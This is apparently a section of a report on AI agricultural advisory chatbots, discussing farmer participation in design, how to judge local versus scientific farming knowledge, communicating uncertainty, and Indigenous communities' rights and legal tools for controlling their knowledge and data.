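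Participants worked in pairs, first trying set questions and scenarios and then using the chatbot freely. They gave feedback in discussions and on digital forms. CABI also tested the chatbot at two plant clinics in Kenya, where farmers bring crop problems to extension workers known as "plant doctors". These tests were less controlled because no one could plan which problems farmers would bring.

Most of the testers were extension workers, which made sense because CABI designed the chatbot for them. They could judge whether an answer would help them advise someone, but a farmer is more likely to know when advice won't work on her land. The Indian workshop did include farmer-producer organisations. CABI reports that testers liked the prototype and that earlier feedback from this consultation shaped it, but it doesn't name a feature that changed or give the number of wrong answers.

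### Consultation that changes nothing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", where involving people makes a project look fair without giving them real influence. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires a long-term partnership. Consultation can become a performance if experts ignore what people tell them.

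Agricultural researchers have tried for decades to involve farmers in their work. *Beyond Adoption* (Shitaye, Desalegne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how they responded to criticism of top-down advice by involving farmers, and how many of these efforts stayed superficial.

One-off consultation can still be useful, as it was for the weather maps. Sloane and colleagues accept it where a longer partnership isn't feasible, provided organisers design it for the people and place concerned. Publishing its results would also help. Mushkani proposes a minimum record of who took part, at which stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input reached those decisions. CABI's account covers the first two points much better than the last two.

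Developers can also report large improvements without involving farmers. *Evolution of a farmer-facing chatbot* (Verma, 2025) describes how an Indian team raised its chatbot's accuracy from just above 50% to 95% in six months. Agricultural experts tested the chatbot, and Verma mentions no tests by farmers. For "farmer needs", the team added features including weather advice and a way to find dealers. Both match what government departments had requested, though farmers may well want them too. Verma doesn't explain how the team measured accuracy, and experts could score an answer as correct even if a farmer couldn't use it.

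### Who speaks for the village

A workshop may record only the views of its most powerful participants. De Sousa and colleagues report that in group trials, women and younger farmers could find it hard to contradict men or elders. IFPRI's *Asking the right questions* recommends learning from farmers' WhatsApp and self-help groups, but cautions that farming networks can exclude people, most often women.

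Even when women speak, a group evaluation may not capture what they do at home. *Innovative approaches to integrating gender into conventional maize breeding* describes a study in Zimbabwe in which farmers, especially women, often grew different varieties from the ones they said they preferred. Women were also more likely to mix maize with other crops and replant saved seed, practices that the trial rules may have excluded. An AI adviser based on those trials would have less information about how women farm.

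Tricot reduces the pressure to agree because each farmer ranks her own plots. Small plots also let people with little land take part. In cassava trials in Nigeria, researchers ask the person who normally processes the crop to judge how well it processes, even if someone else signed up. However, farmers who work individually don't get to correct one another. In a workshop, farmers could answer privately first and then discuss their answers.

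### Unpaid work

Users often improve AI systems without knowing it, by correcting mistakes or asking questions. Digital Green's model answers, for example, began with farmers' questions. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), a contribution counts as participation only if people know they are participating. Sloane and colleagues want companies to treat such contributions as work, by asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering compensation.

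Few of the 426 tricot participants interviewed in Asia, Africa and Central America expected money. Many farmers in India wanted to keep the seed, while those in Honduras valued training and those in Ethiopia wanted farming advice. In Kenya, farmers suggested a T-shirt with the project's logo, so their neighbours would know they had taken part. de Sousa and colleagues worry that payment could turn a shared investigation into a transaction.

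That argument is reasonable for a trial, where farmers usually keep the harvest, but much weaker for a chatbot workshop, where a farmer may lose a day's work and get nothing in return. Developers should pay farmers for that day, as Samiksha paid its workers.

### Small groups and large services

Sloane and colleagues also see a conflict between participation, which depends on local context, and software companies' aim of reaching new places at little extra cost. A sowing map from Umzimkulu won't help farmers in Bihar, so a company that expands there has to pay for new workshops. Even the weather startup, which credits farmers with improving its product, wants a faster method because it is under pressure to get products to market.

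Some participatory methods have reached a large scale. Tricot trials have covered about 150,000 plots. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which contributors, some without formal training, helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. Tricot grew by using nearly the same routine everywhere. De Sousa and colleagues say that a more open-ended approach could be expected to fit local conditions better, but it needs more expertise and is easily disrupted when staff leave.

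A service with a million users could therefore use cheap, standard methods widely and hold workshops where they are most needed. For instance, if farmers in one valley keep rejecting the recommended sowing date, the developers could hold their first workshop there.

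## Who decides whether local knowledge is reliable?

Somebody has to judge whether a local rule is sound before an AI adviser can pass it on. The bean growers' two-week wait on wet clay, for example, contradicts the county manual. In most services, an agronomist makes the judgement. Anthropologists and philosophers were arguing about who should decide such questions long before language models existed.

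### Is there a line between local and scientific knowledge?

In the 1950s and 1960s, development theorists saw Indigenous knowledge as inefficient and an obstacle to progress. By the 1990s, many of their successors wanted to preserve and use it. In *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge*, Agrawal (1995) argued that both groups were wrong to sort knowledge into two kinds.

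People who defend the division between Indigenous and scientific knowledge usually point to subject matter, method or context. Peruvian farmers classify potatoes much as taxonomists classify plants, and science affects almost every part of daily life in the West, which counts against the claim that Indigenous knowledge is about making a living while science is abstract. Agrawal argues that philosophers have tried for centuries to find a test that separates science from everything else, and have failed. Farmers' attitudes to new ideas also range from rejection to admiration, as scientists' do, so it is hard to maintain that science is open to new ideas and Indigenous knowledge is closed.

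Technical solutions often failed in development projects because planners ignored the societies receiving them, which suggests that the solutions depended on their original setting. This weakens the argument from context, which holds that local knowledge belongs to one place while science works anywhere. The two supposed kinds of knowledge have also mixed since at least the fifteenth century. For example, farmers in Umzimkulu use local wild greens to judge when to sow maize, a crop that came from the Americas.

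Agrawal is right that no sharp line separates indigenous from scientific knowledge and that the labels are a poor guide, but some claims are still better supported than others. A trial with untreated plots can show that a spray did nothing, which is very hard to see in a single field where the pests might have left anyway. How well a claim is supported depends on whether somebody has made a comparison like that, and farmers sometimes have when the manual's writers have not.

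Agrawal does not accept every claim to knowledge either. He writes that claims must "undergo a process of validation by a community of peers", but this requirement does not specify who a bean grower's peers are.

### What a database leaves out

In the 1990s, advocates of Indigenous knowledge wanted to collect it in national and international archives that planners could search. Agrawal compared this to keeping seeds in a bank, which biologists were coming to see as the least desirable way to preserve genetic variety. He predicted "a mausoleum for knowledge", because archived practices would stay the same while farmers kept adapting theirs to changing needs.

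In a later article, *Indigenous Knowledge and the Politics of Classification* (2002), Agrawal described how a practice gets into such a database. Compilers isolate the part they consider useful, validate it by scientific criteria, and generalise it so that people elsewhere can use it. With the bean growers, they might isolate "wait two weeks", test it at a research station and recommend it for clay soils. The recommendation would omit the growers' habit of checking the soil by hand, so in a dry year a farmer who follows it will wait for no reason.

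A record that includes the place, the soil and the reason for a practice avoids some of this damage, but it still omits any conditions that nobody thought to mention.

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) offers an explanation of why people leave so much out. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical skill gained by dealing with changing conditions, such as steering a boat through a particular harbour. Such skill is hard to reduce to rules because the situations never repeat exactly. In a Malaysian village where Scott lived, red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An elderly neighbour knew that small black ants would fight them and would lay their eggs in rolled palm fronds. Without following a manual, he put out fronds, waited for the eggs, and moved the fronds to the tree.

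Now that Scott has written it down, however, a language model can repeat it. Another of his examples is even easier to codify. According to a well-known story, a Native American named Squanto told English settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. Scott points out that this rule works in more places than a calendar date would, because oaks come into leaf later where spring is later. Some metis is therefore harder to codify than other metis, and the neighbour's skill in observing ants can't be put into a sentence the way the oak-leaf rule can.

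Scott also accepts that some practical skills are not worth preserving. Few people need to start a fire with flint once they can buy matches. He mainly criticises the state, whereas a nonprofit runs FarmerChat. The anthropologist Tania Li, in *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005), argues that Scott's picture of an all-seeing state leaves out the scientists, social reformers and nongovernmental organisations that also try to govern how people live.

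### When there was no plan to record

A database entry about a crop mixture implies that the farmer chose the mixture. The anthropologist Paul Richards questioned this in a short 1989 chapter, which Glover examines at length in *Farming as a performance*. Richards's example was Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria, who plant sorghum when the rains begin. If the rains stop and the sorghum dies, they replant, often with a different mix of seed, until something grows or they run out of seed. They may also add back-up crops between the rows.

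When several crops grow together in a field, their layout is "not a design but a result", in Richards's words. It results from what happened to one farmer in one season, so a visiting scientist who looks for the reason the crops suit one another is mistaking it for a plan. An AI adviser that recommended the same mixture to a neighbour would be recommending the outcome of last year's weather. It would be more useful to record what the farmer did after each failure, and what she would have done if the second planting had survived.

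Richards also thought that formal trials miss part of what makes farming succeed. In a Mende village in Sierra Leone, he saw work parties get much more done when somebody drummed for them. The gain was about as large as extension officers could hope for from the techniques they recommended, yet agronomists ignored it. Glover adds that controlled trials deliberately remove such influences, along with the urgency felt by a farmer who has to eat what she grows.

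Other anthropologists have questioned how much of farming is improvised. Stone's *Agriculture as spectacle* (2018) argues that people often farm to produce a particular appearance. *Planners or performers* (1996), a study of dryland farming in Burkina Faso, finds that farmers pursue symbolic ends as well as agricultural ones. Richards's own later work, *Peasant farming as improvisation*, describes a good deal of planning. Mende household heads announce in December or January where they will grow the family's rice, and men then cut the trees based on how fire will spread through the dry brush. They improvise the burning itself, and some light the fire a week or two early if they fear rain.

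So a reviewer can't tell from a field whether the farmer planned it, and has to ask.

### Giving a speaker too little credit

A reviewer who asks about local knowledge also has to decide how far to believe the answer. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that a speaker suffers this injustice when a hearer gives her less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves a Black defendant despite clear evidence of his innocence. The hearer may fail to learn something, and the prejudice insults the speaker's ability to know things.

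If a woman reports that early beans rot, an agronomist who discounts her report because she never went to school commits testimonial injustice. He does not if he doubts her because he read something that wrongly convinced him the valley floor drains well. Fricker treats such mistakes as innocent, and even careless research counts only if prejudice is behind the low opinion of the speaker. Much of what keeps local knowledge out of AI advisers is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because elders whose knowledge was never recorded were not disbelieved.

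In another of Fricker's cases, which is closer to what reviewers do, the referees of a scientific journal have a dogmatic prejudice against one research method and distrust any paper that uses it. She calls this injustice "incidental" because the researchers don't face the same prejudice in the rest of their lives. Farmers who are poor, female or Indigenous often do face the same prejudice elsewhere, such as at the bank or the clinic, and she considers such "systematic" cases central.

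Fricker thinks a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth, so farmers have no claim to be believed whatever they say. She also thinks that giving someone too much credibility does not normally wrong them. In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey replies that credibility can be in limited supply, and that giving too much of it can wrong people too. This seems right for an adviser that has to give one sowing date. If the reviewers trust the manual more than its evidence warrants, the growers lose out even though nobody thinks badly of them.

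*Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* argues that disbelief wrongs a speaker when the hearer could not justify it to her. This suggests that a service that rejects a farmer's rule should give her a reason she can examine, such as "We tested it on clay like yours and the yield fell." Telling her "It isn't in the literature" gives her nothing to answer.

### Admitting only what science has confirmed

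A service could avoid these judgements by accepting only practices that have passed a scientific test. The case for this is strongest when the service is large. A bad tip from a neighbour may ruin a few fields before people notice, whereas an AI adviser can give the same tip to thousands of farmers in a week. People also remember the years when a practice seemed to work. If beans sown after a ceremony do well in three years of good rain, the rain may be the only reason.

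Some traditional practices are harmful in ways their users can easily miss. Farmers and gardeners in many countries have long soaked tobacco leaves in water and sprayed the liquid on aphids. The nicotine kills the insects, but it also passes through human skin and can poison the person who mixes the spray. A farmer can see the dead aphids the same day, but if she feels sick that evening, she may blame something she ate. Toxicologists can identify this danger, which she would probably not discover from experience.

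The bean growers are the hard case for this position because they have years of experience but no formal trial. A strict rule would exclude their practice, along with most of those that SEVA has documented but can't afford to test, just as if they had been tested and failed.

The rule would also exclude far more than its supporters expect. The manual's sowing date may never have been tested on the valley floor either. If the service drops every recommendation that nobody has tested on similar land, it will have very little advice for anyone there. If it keeps the manual's date and drops the growers', it is relying on the reputation of the institution that published the manual.

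### Accepting a community's own authority

The opposite policy is to admit a practice when the community that holds it vouches for it. The people who use a practice live with the results on their land, year after year. As Glover explains, Richards compared agricultural scientists to music critics, who may know a great deal but could not give the performance and lose little if it goes badly. Scientists may also not know what would count as success. A farmer can accept a smaller harvest to meet obligations to relatives, which a yield figure leaves out. Richards concluded that farming was "not corrigible by outsiders".

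Communities should not be the only judges of their own knowledge. Farmers who encountered fall armyworm for the first time could learn a lot from outsiders who had studied it. And a community that vouches for tobacco spray is right that it works against aphids, but the spray can still harm the person handling it.

It can also be unclear who speaks for the community. Outsiders can choose the wrong people, as may have happened when a forecasting study in Ghana left out the *sabanda*, the bearers of rain knowledge. Even the right people may vouch for a sign that is no longer reliable.

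Richards also draws on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who held that there is no neutral standpoint for settling conflicts between different ways of ordering a society. That is a good reason for an agronomist not to tell a village what its farming is for. The argument is weaker when the question is whether seed rots in wet clay, because people's values don't change the answer. A community can have the final say on what a practice means and when it has served its purpose, and still be wrong about how the practice affects the beans.

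### One standard for every source

A third policy is to ask the same questions about a claim whether it comes from the growers, the manual or a seed company. What exactly is the claim, what evidence supports it on land like this, and what happens if it is wrong?

Some simple arithmetic shows why the last question matters. Let *p* be the chance that a practice works, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. On average, a farmer comes out ahead when *p* × *G* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means that

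p > L / (G + L)

These invented examples use the formula for three pieces of advice:

| Advice | Gain if it works | Loss if it doesn't | Chance of working needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter wood ash around seedlings to keep off pests | $10 | $1 | 9% |
| Wait two weeks to sow beans on wet clay | $30 | $20 | 40% |
| Buy a new soil treatment | $20 | $80 | 80% |

If reviewers think each of these practices has an even chance of working, the adviser can suggest the ash and the wait but not the purchase. The stakes determine how likely a practice must be to work before the adviser suggests it. Reviewers can still judge how likely it is to work from the evidence, as Fricker requires, without believing the growers more or less because of what is at stake.

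The formula gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained. Losses should count for more when a family has no savings, which raises the chance of success needed to justify trying the practice. Testing it on a small strip doesn't change the odds, but it limits the loss and shows the farmer what happens on her own soil. Poisoning doesn't belong in the table, because no saving on aphids would justify a serious risk of it.

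The same test applies to official advice. Suppose the soil treatment comes from a government manual that cites trials at a research station with deep, fertile soil. Those trials are good evidence about that soil but much weaker evidence about a worn-out hillside. The manual's advice would still need to meet the 80% threshold for the hillside, and it might not. Its advice on pesticide safety will usually pass the test easily, since a toxic dose is much the same from place to place.

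Agrawal complained that even admirers of Indigenous practices insisted that "they must first pass a scientific criterion of validity". If reviewers accept only written trials with statistics, they will shut out most farmers, even though the standard is the same for everyone. Institutes can pay for trials and villages generally can't, so the institutes will always appear to know more.

Reviewers can reduce this bias by accepting other kinds of evidence. Three growers who each sow half a plot early and half late have made a real comparison. If farmers in two villages with little contact report the same effect, that is also some evidence, and so is a farmer's account of the years when her own rule failed. Reviewers should mark a practice as unknown when evidence is missing, and a service that earns money from farmers' questions could pay to test some of the promising ones.

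Who applies the standard also matters. A toxicologist should judge whether a spray is poisonous, and the growers should judge what their practice is for. Growers and an agronomist should judge together whether beans rot on the valley floor, and write down their reasons. Richards describes Douglas's preference for "clumsy" arrangements, in which each side can see some of its values reflected. One example is Northern Ireland's Parades Commission, which decides when and where rival communities may march. A joint panel of growers and agronomists would be slow and sometimes awkward, but neither group could quietly overrule the other.

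This policy is the easiest of the three to defend. It excludes the tobacco spray, includes the bean rule along with its conditions, and does not treat the manual's advice as reliable just because it appears in a manual.

### When the ritual is part of the technique

Some farming practices involve social customs as well as claims about crops. Development agencies have long told Mende farmers to stop burning the bush to clear land for rice. According to Richards, this advice has had no effect, partly because the agencies overlook how this kind of farming is tied to marriage and to customs around death. The burning is one step in a yearly sequence in which men take turns clearing one another's land and women take charge of the growing crop.

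A soil scientist can measure what fire does to the soil, and that evidence should count. But it doesn't show that a household could replace burning with compost without changing anything else. Advice to stop burning is also a prediction about what will happen to shared work and family obligations, and the agencies have tested that prediction even less than farmers have tested their own claims.

Reviewers can sometimes test a ritual separately from the work it accompanies. For example, they could compare how much land a work party clears with and without drumming, and include the drumming in the advice if the drummed group clears more. Other rituals have a practical purpose that a trial on a single field would not reveal. If a ceremony marks the day when everyone moves their animals off the fallow land, a farmer who skips it and plants early may lose her potatoes to a neighbour's sheep.

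Some rituals can't and shouldn't be separated from the farming technique, because the people who perform them would consider it a different practice if a prayer were left out. Reviewers could then compare farms that follow the whole practice with farms that don't, although there may be too few farms for a clear result. Without a clear result, the adviser can still truthfully report that people in the village follow the practice, and describe it as they do. It should not estimate whether the prayer works or present the technique without the prayer as the village's method.

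### What to tell a farmer when the evidence is thin

Fricker imagines an overworked family doctor whose patients ask questions that need a specialist. They have no one else to ask, and they trust him more than his training justifies. Admitting his limits would damage their confidence in him, so he carries the burden of knowing that his best advice might mislead them.

Farmers can easily trust an AI adviser too much in the same way, since it answers quickly and fluently whether or not it has good evidence. The sesame farmer in Chuzhou stopped checking with experts after a year of useful answers. But the doctor's reason for keeping quiet about uncertainty is weaker here. A farmer who knows which answers are uncertain can still trust the others, and she can test a doubtful one on a few rows, which a patient can't do with a diagnosis.

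Candour doesn't mean adding "consult an expert" to every reply. The adviser should give its best suggestion first, then say where the evidence comes from and how the farmer could check. For a family with worn-out soil that asks about fertiliser, the answer might be:

The state recommends two bags of fertiliser per hectare, but that figure comes from trials on better soil, and maize on worn-out land sometimes hardly responds. Before buying enough for the whole field, a farmer on poorer soil can fertilise four short rows, leave the next four without any, and compare the cobs at harvest. A farmer who used fertiliser last year and saw no difference would do better to spend the money on something else.

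An advisory system should be equally frank about local practices and official ones. "The state recommends" sounds firmer than "some farmers say", even when the farmers have worked that soil for ten seasons and the state has no experience there. For both, the system should say where the evidence comes from and what kind it is. It must also distinguish "nobody has tested this here" from "tests here found that it doesn't work", because a farmer might sensibly try an untested practice but should usually avoid one that failed local tests.

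If the growers and the manual disagree, the advisory system should tell the farmer. If it gives only the manual's date because the growers' rule is unproven, she will think the date is settled.

An adviser should be honest about why people use a dangerous practice. A farmer who has watched tobacco water kill aphids won't believe that it is useless. She is more likely to listen if the adviser admits that it works, explains that the nicotine can poison her through her skin, and suggests soapy water instead.

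## Who has the right to control this knowledge?

The bean growers in the invented valley with the wet clay allow an adviser to share their two-week rule with local farmers, but not to publish it or train a model on it. A developer might ask why the growers should have a say, since they don't own the fact that seed rots in wet ground, and anyone could learn their sowing date by watching their fields.

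### Why communities claim control

Indigenous peoples base their broadest claim on self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself. They governed their lands before today's states existed, and they argue that this authority includes decisions about their knowledge. Indigenous data sovereignty is the same claim applied to data. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) is a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council. It defines Indigenous data as any information that comes from Indigenous peoples, describes them or may affect them. That includes a sowing rule, a satellite map of a village's fields, and a log of the questions its farmers ask a chatbot. A people with this right can refuse a request to use its knowledge or data without showing that the use would cause harm.

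Maps and records can cause harm even when they contain no secrets. The Expert Mechanism cites a submission from the nonprofit IT for Change, which reported that India's programme to digitise land records dispossessed Indigenous Adivasi communities because it did not account for land they held collectively. An AI farm adviser that uses such records could also overlook collectively held land.

Past appropriation is another reason for caution. In 1999 an American seed dealer, Larry Proctor, obtained a US patent on a yellow bean he had bred from beans bought in Mexico, where farmers had grown yellow beans for generations. He demanded royalties from importers, and Mexican exporters lost sales. An international research centre challenged him, but it took until 2009 for an appeals court to confirm that the patent was invalid.

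A model can absorb knowledge without anyone patenting it. In *EMRIP19* (2026), a statement to UN experts, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus says that governments, academics and companies are already turning Indigenous languages and knowledge into AI datasets without consent. The statement doesn't name any datasets, but developers do collect huge amounts of web text without asking the people it describes.

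Communities also want a fair return. The bean growers lost seed for years before they learned how long to wait, and a company that charges for their advice would profit from those losses. The Expert Mechanism notes that many Inuit in Greenland are tired of constant research that brings no visible improvement to their lives. In one example of repayment, South Africa's rooibos industry agreed in 2019 to pay a levy of 1.5% of the tea's farm price to the Khoi and San peoples, who knew the plant's uses first.

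Some knowledge comes with a duty of secrecy. A people may allow only certain families, or only women, to learn it, or may tell it only at one time of year. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports a warning from Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo woman from Chad and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, that drones and mapping tools can expose sacred sites. Similarly, if a farming advisory system tells callers where a valuable wild plant grows, traders may strip the site within a season.

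Paying people for their knowledge can give them a fair return, but it can't make the knowledge secret again once it has been shared. The bean growers could reasonably ask for credit and a share of any income, but they would have a weaker case for stopping a neighbour from repeating what he saw over the fence.

### OCAP and CARE

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles in the late 1990s while setting up their own health survey. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, partly in response to the FAIR principles, which are meant to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four FAIR criteria even if the people it came from never agreed to its release.

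| Principle | What it means | Applied to a recorded planting rule |
|---|---|---|
| **OCAP:** Ownership | A community owns its information collectively | The recording belongs to the community, not the interviewer |
| Control | The community decides how others collect and use it | Its council approves the interview and each new use |
| Access | The community can get information about itself, whoever holds it | The developer hands over recordings and transcripts |
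| Possession | The community physically holds the data | The files are on a computer that the community runs |
| **CARE:** Collective benefit | The community gains from the use of its data | Its farmers get better advice, or a share of the income |
| Authority to control | The community's own institutions govern the data | It can limit or withdraw permission |
| Responsibility | Users of the data must show how they support the community | The developer reports back and trains local staff |
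| Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | A prayer stays out of the database if the elders want that |

Possession is the most practical of these because a community that holds the only copy of a file can refuse to send it, instead of relying on the developer to keep a promise of control.

The Expert Mechanism recommends CARE as a minimum where a people has no framework of its own. It also distinguishes data sovereignty, which only Indigenous peoples can exercise, from data governance, which any company or agency holding their data can implement. Digital Green could therefore follow CARE without waiting for a new law.

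CARE and OCAP are voluntary, though, and an organisation can endorse them without changing much. In New Zealand, Māori experts designed a data governance model for the whole public service. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori body that published the model, told the Expert Mechanism that agencies had put little of it into practice and that outsiders still controlled a large amount of Māori data.

### What consent would have to cover

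Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, before an activity starts, and with an understanding of its consequences. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objects to treating a click on "I agree" as consent, because many people have not read or understood the terms and decisions about collective knowledge belong to the community under its customary law. For example, a farmer who accepts an app's terms can consent to the use of her own phone number, but not to the use of knowledge that belongs to her village.

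Chatbots also make it hard to obtain consent beforehand. Suppose a farmer sends a voice note complaining that the chatbot recommended a bad sowing date, and explains what her grandmother taught her. The service now has that knowledge before anyone has asked for permission. Staff could use the note to correct the advice she receives, but keep it out of the knowledge base and training data until she agrees and, where permission must be given collectively, her community does too.

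Permission should also be specific. The growers might allow an adviser to quote their rule in the valley but refuse to let an outside company use it in a model, and they may want to review the agreement after two seasons. They need to know which of these uses they can reverse. Many farmers don't read easily, so a recorded conversation could be better than a form. The Expert Mechanism suggests recording consultations on audio or video, if everyone agrees, so that people can later check whether the developer kept its promises.

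Farmers can hardly consent freely if refusing means losing the advisory service. A farmer should be able to ask about armyworm without having to share her village's planting rules.

### What the law gives

Four international texts bear most directly on farming knowledge, and none of them mentions training an AI model.

Under Article 31 of the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge and their intellectual property in it. The knowledge covered includes knowledge of seeds, medicines and the properties of plants and animals. The right is broad enough to cover a model trained on that knowledge, and the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reads the declaration as giving Indigenous peoples control over data about their lives and lands. But a declaration doesn't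 bind states as a treaty does, and Article 31 calls on states, not companies, to protect the right. In most countries, a Quechua village that found its potato knowledge in a model could not sue the developer under Article 31 alone.

The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, is a binding treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity. It covers genetic resources, meaning plant, animal or microbial material with hereditary units of actual or potential value. Article 7 requires parties to take measures, in line with their own law, so that outsiders get consent from Indigenous and local communities before accessing traditional knowledge associated with these resources. Article 5 calls for sharing the benefits.

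A developer who interviews farmers about which wild potato resists blight may well need consent under a national law based on the protocol. The protocol is much less likely to cover a rule about when to sow beans on clay, because the rule concerns timing and soil rather than the bean's genes. It is even less likely to cover copying from a published study. The European Union's regulation, for example, covers traditional knowledge only if a contract over the genetic resource describes it, and a company that scrapes websites has no such contract. The United States, home to several of the largest AI developers, has not joined the protocol.

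The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 2001, deals most directly with farming. Article 9 recognises the contribution of local and Indigenous communities and farmers everywhere to the world's crops. Under this article, governments should protect farmers' traditional knowledge relevant to plant genetic resources, their right to a fair share of the benefits from using those resources, and their right to take part in national decisions about them. These rights also cover farmers who are not Indigenous. However, each government decides what to do "as appropriate" and subject to its own laws. A country could base a rule on AI training on Article 9, but the article itself does not restrict developers.

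The newest text is a 2024 treaty from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. If an invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with a genetic resource, the patent applicant must disclose which Indigenous people or local community provided the knowledge, or another source. The treaty would have made it harder to get a patent like the one on the yellow bean without saying where the material came from. According to WIPO, it takes effect three months after 15 ratifications or accessions. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) reports that it had four by July 2026, from Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru. The United States firmly opposes it.

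This treaty is about patent applications, so it wouldn't apply to training a model. It could apply if somebody used the model to invent a plant-based pesticide and then tried to patent it. Even then, an applicant who doesn't know the source can declare that, and a person who got the idea from a chatbot might honestly not know. At a September 2026 event reported by WHO (2026), the law professor Margo Bagley similarly said that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on traditional knowledge while making it harder to trace who contributed.

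National laws can go further. Kenya's 2016 law on traditional knowledge includes farming knowledge and gives communities rights over its use. Peru's 2002 law on Indigenous peoples' knowledge about plants and animals requires payment in some cases even when that knowledge has recently become public. Both laws predate today's language models, and proving that a model's answer came from a particular village would be difficult.

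Copyright doesn't give communities control over their farming knowledge. It protects the words in a recording or article rather than the farming rule they express, and the copyright often belongs to the researcher who wrote the rule down.

### What UN bodies have recommended since 2025

WIPO's members are negotiating a broader agreement on traditional knowledge that could apply outside the patent system. Their March 2026 session ended without consensus on any proposed changes to the text, according to Namboodiri's *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled* (2026). Delegates disagreed about who should benefit and whether protection should apply to past uses. The question of past uses matters for AI because models have already learned from decades of published research. WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) lists four topics for the session's information-sharing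 meetings, none of them AI.

The advice attached to a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on states and private companies to recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over their data. It applies this to generative AI and calls on states to hold AI producers and users accountable if they violate intellectual property rights. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Draft report* (2025) makes the milder recommendation that UN agencies working on AI include Indigenous peoples in their processes.

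At the Expert Mechanism's July 2026 panel on AI, Maren Storslett of Norway's Sámi Parliament asked for "real influence" over how developers collect and use data about Sámi languages and knowledge, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Australia's speaker supported Indigenous data sovereignty and clearer ways to obtain redress. The legal scholar Vasily Nemechkin called for an international complaints mechanism. This would do more than another statement of principle, because a village whose knowledge has ended up in a foreign company's model currently has no obvious place to complain.

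According to the Expert Mechanism, FAO and two Indigenous rights organisations have been developing guidelines on creating knowledge with Indigenous peoples and engaging with them ethically. The guidelines could shape how researchers interview farmers for an AI adviser, but they would not bind a company that later copies the published interviews.

### A licence, labels and a library

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has gone furthest in using a licence to control data. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. Companies offered to buy recordings, but Te Hiku refused. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku sees itself as looking after the recordings for the people they came from, and lets others use them only for purposes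 that benefit Māori.

A farmers' organisation could do the same with recordings of planting rules, but a licence binds only the people who get the data under it. Te Hiku had turned companies away, but OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser on Māori speech from elsewhere. The training data for Whisper, released in 2022, included more than 1,300 hours collected from the internet that OpenAI had labelled as Māori.

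Traditional Knowledge Labels inform users how a community wants its knowledge to be used. The nonprofit Local Contexts provides the labels, which communities can adapt and attach to records in archives and databases. Different labels show that material is for a particular season, that only women should use it, that the community wants credit, or that commercial use is ruled out. Labels suit knowledge already held by a museum or university, where the community may have no legal rights over the recording.

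Traditional Knowledge Labels have no legal force of their own, and software that copies only the text of a page will omit them. They work better inside an AI farm advisory system, which could check the labels before each answer and withhold a seasonal rule outside the months it is meant for.

After India fought foreign patents on turmeric and neem, its government began to collect treatments from old medical texts and translate them for patent examiners. The resulting Traditional Knowledge Digital Library now has more than 400,000 entries. An examiner who finds a supposed invention there can reject the application because the idea isn't new.

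This has stopped or narrowed many patents, but it does not stop anyone from using the knowledge without a patent. The library also covers mostly medical knowledge from written sources, so it would not include a farmer's oral rule about clay. Officials have limited access mainly to patent offices, which protects the collection from copying but also prevents Indian farmers from consulting it.

### Keeping the data at home

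A community would gain possession, the last of the OCAP principles, if it hosted an adviser on its own computers or on those of a partner it trusts. Some of the AIEP teams, mainly in India, moved to servers inside the country, but Collis and colleagues say they did so to reduce delays. Using a local server does not by itself give farmers a say over the data, because a company can still control the server.

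Local hosting also requires money for computers and people to install updates and help users when the system stops working. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads the Sámi AI Lab in Norway, told Mongabay that there are Sámi developers who want to build AI for their own people, but no money to hire them. He also warned against projects in which outside funders reduce Indigenous partners to a small minority.

A local server can't control what happens to an answer after it is given. A farmer who hears a rule can repeat it, and a company could ask the AI adviser thousands of questions and save the replies. Limiting the number of questions per caller would slow the company down.

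Communities can control their knowledge and still use AI. Mongabay reports that Indigenous herders in Chad combine their own maps with satellite data and predictive software to anticipate severe droughts and secure the corridors they use to move their animals. Ibrahim says that AI can support Indigenous stewardship "if it is used on our terms".

### Taking knowledge back

If the bean growers withdraw their permission, an editor of a RAG system deletes the record and its embedding so that the search can no longer find it. The editor also has to remove other copies, which may be in backups, logs of old answers, or a store of approved replies like the one in the Ghanaian pest adviser. A company that supplies the language model may also have kept the text.

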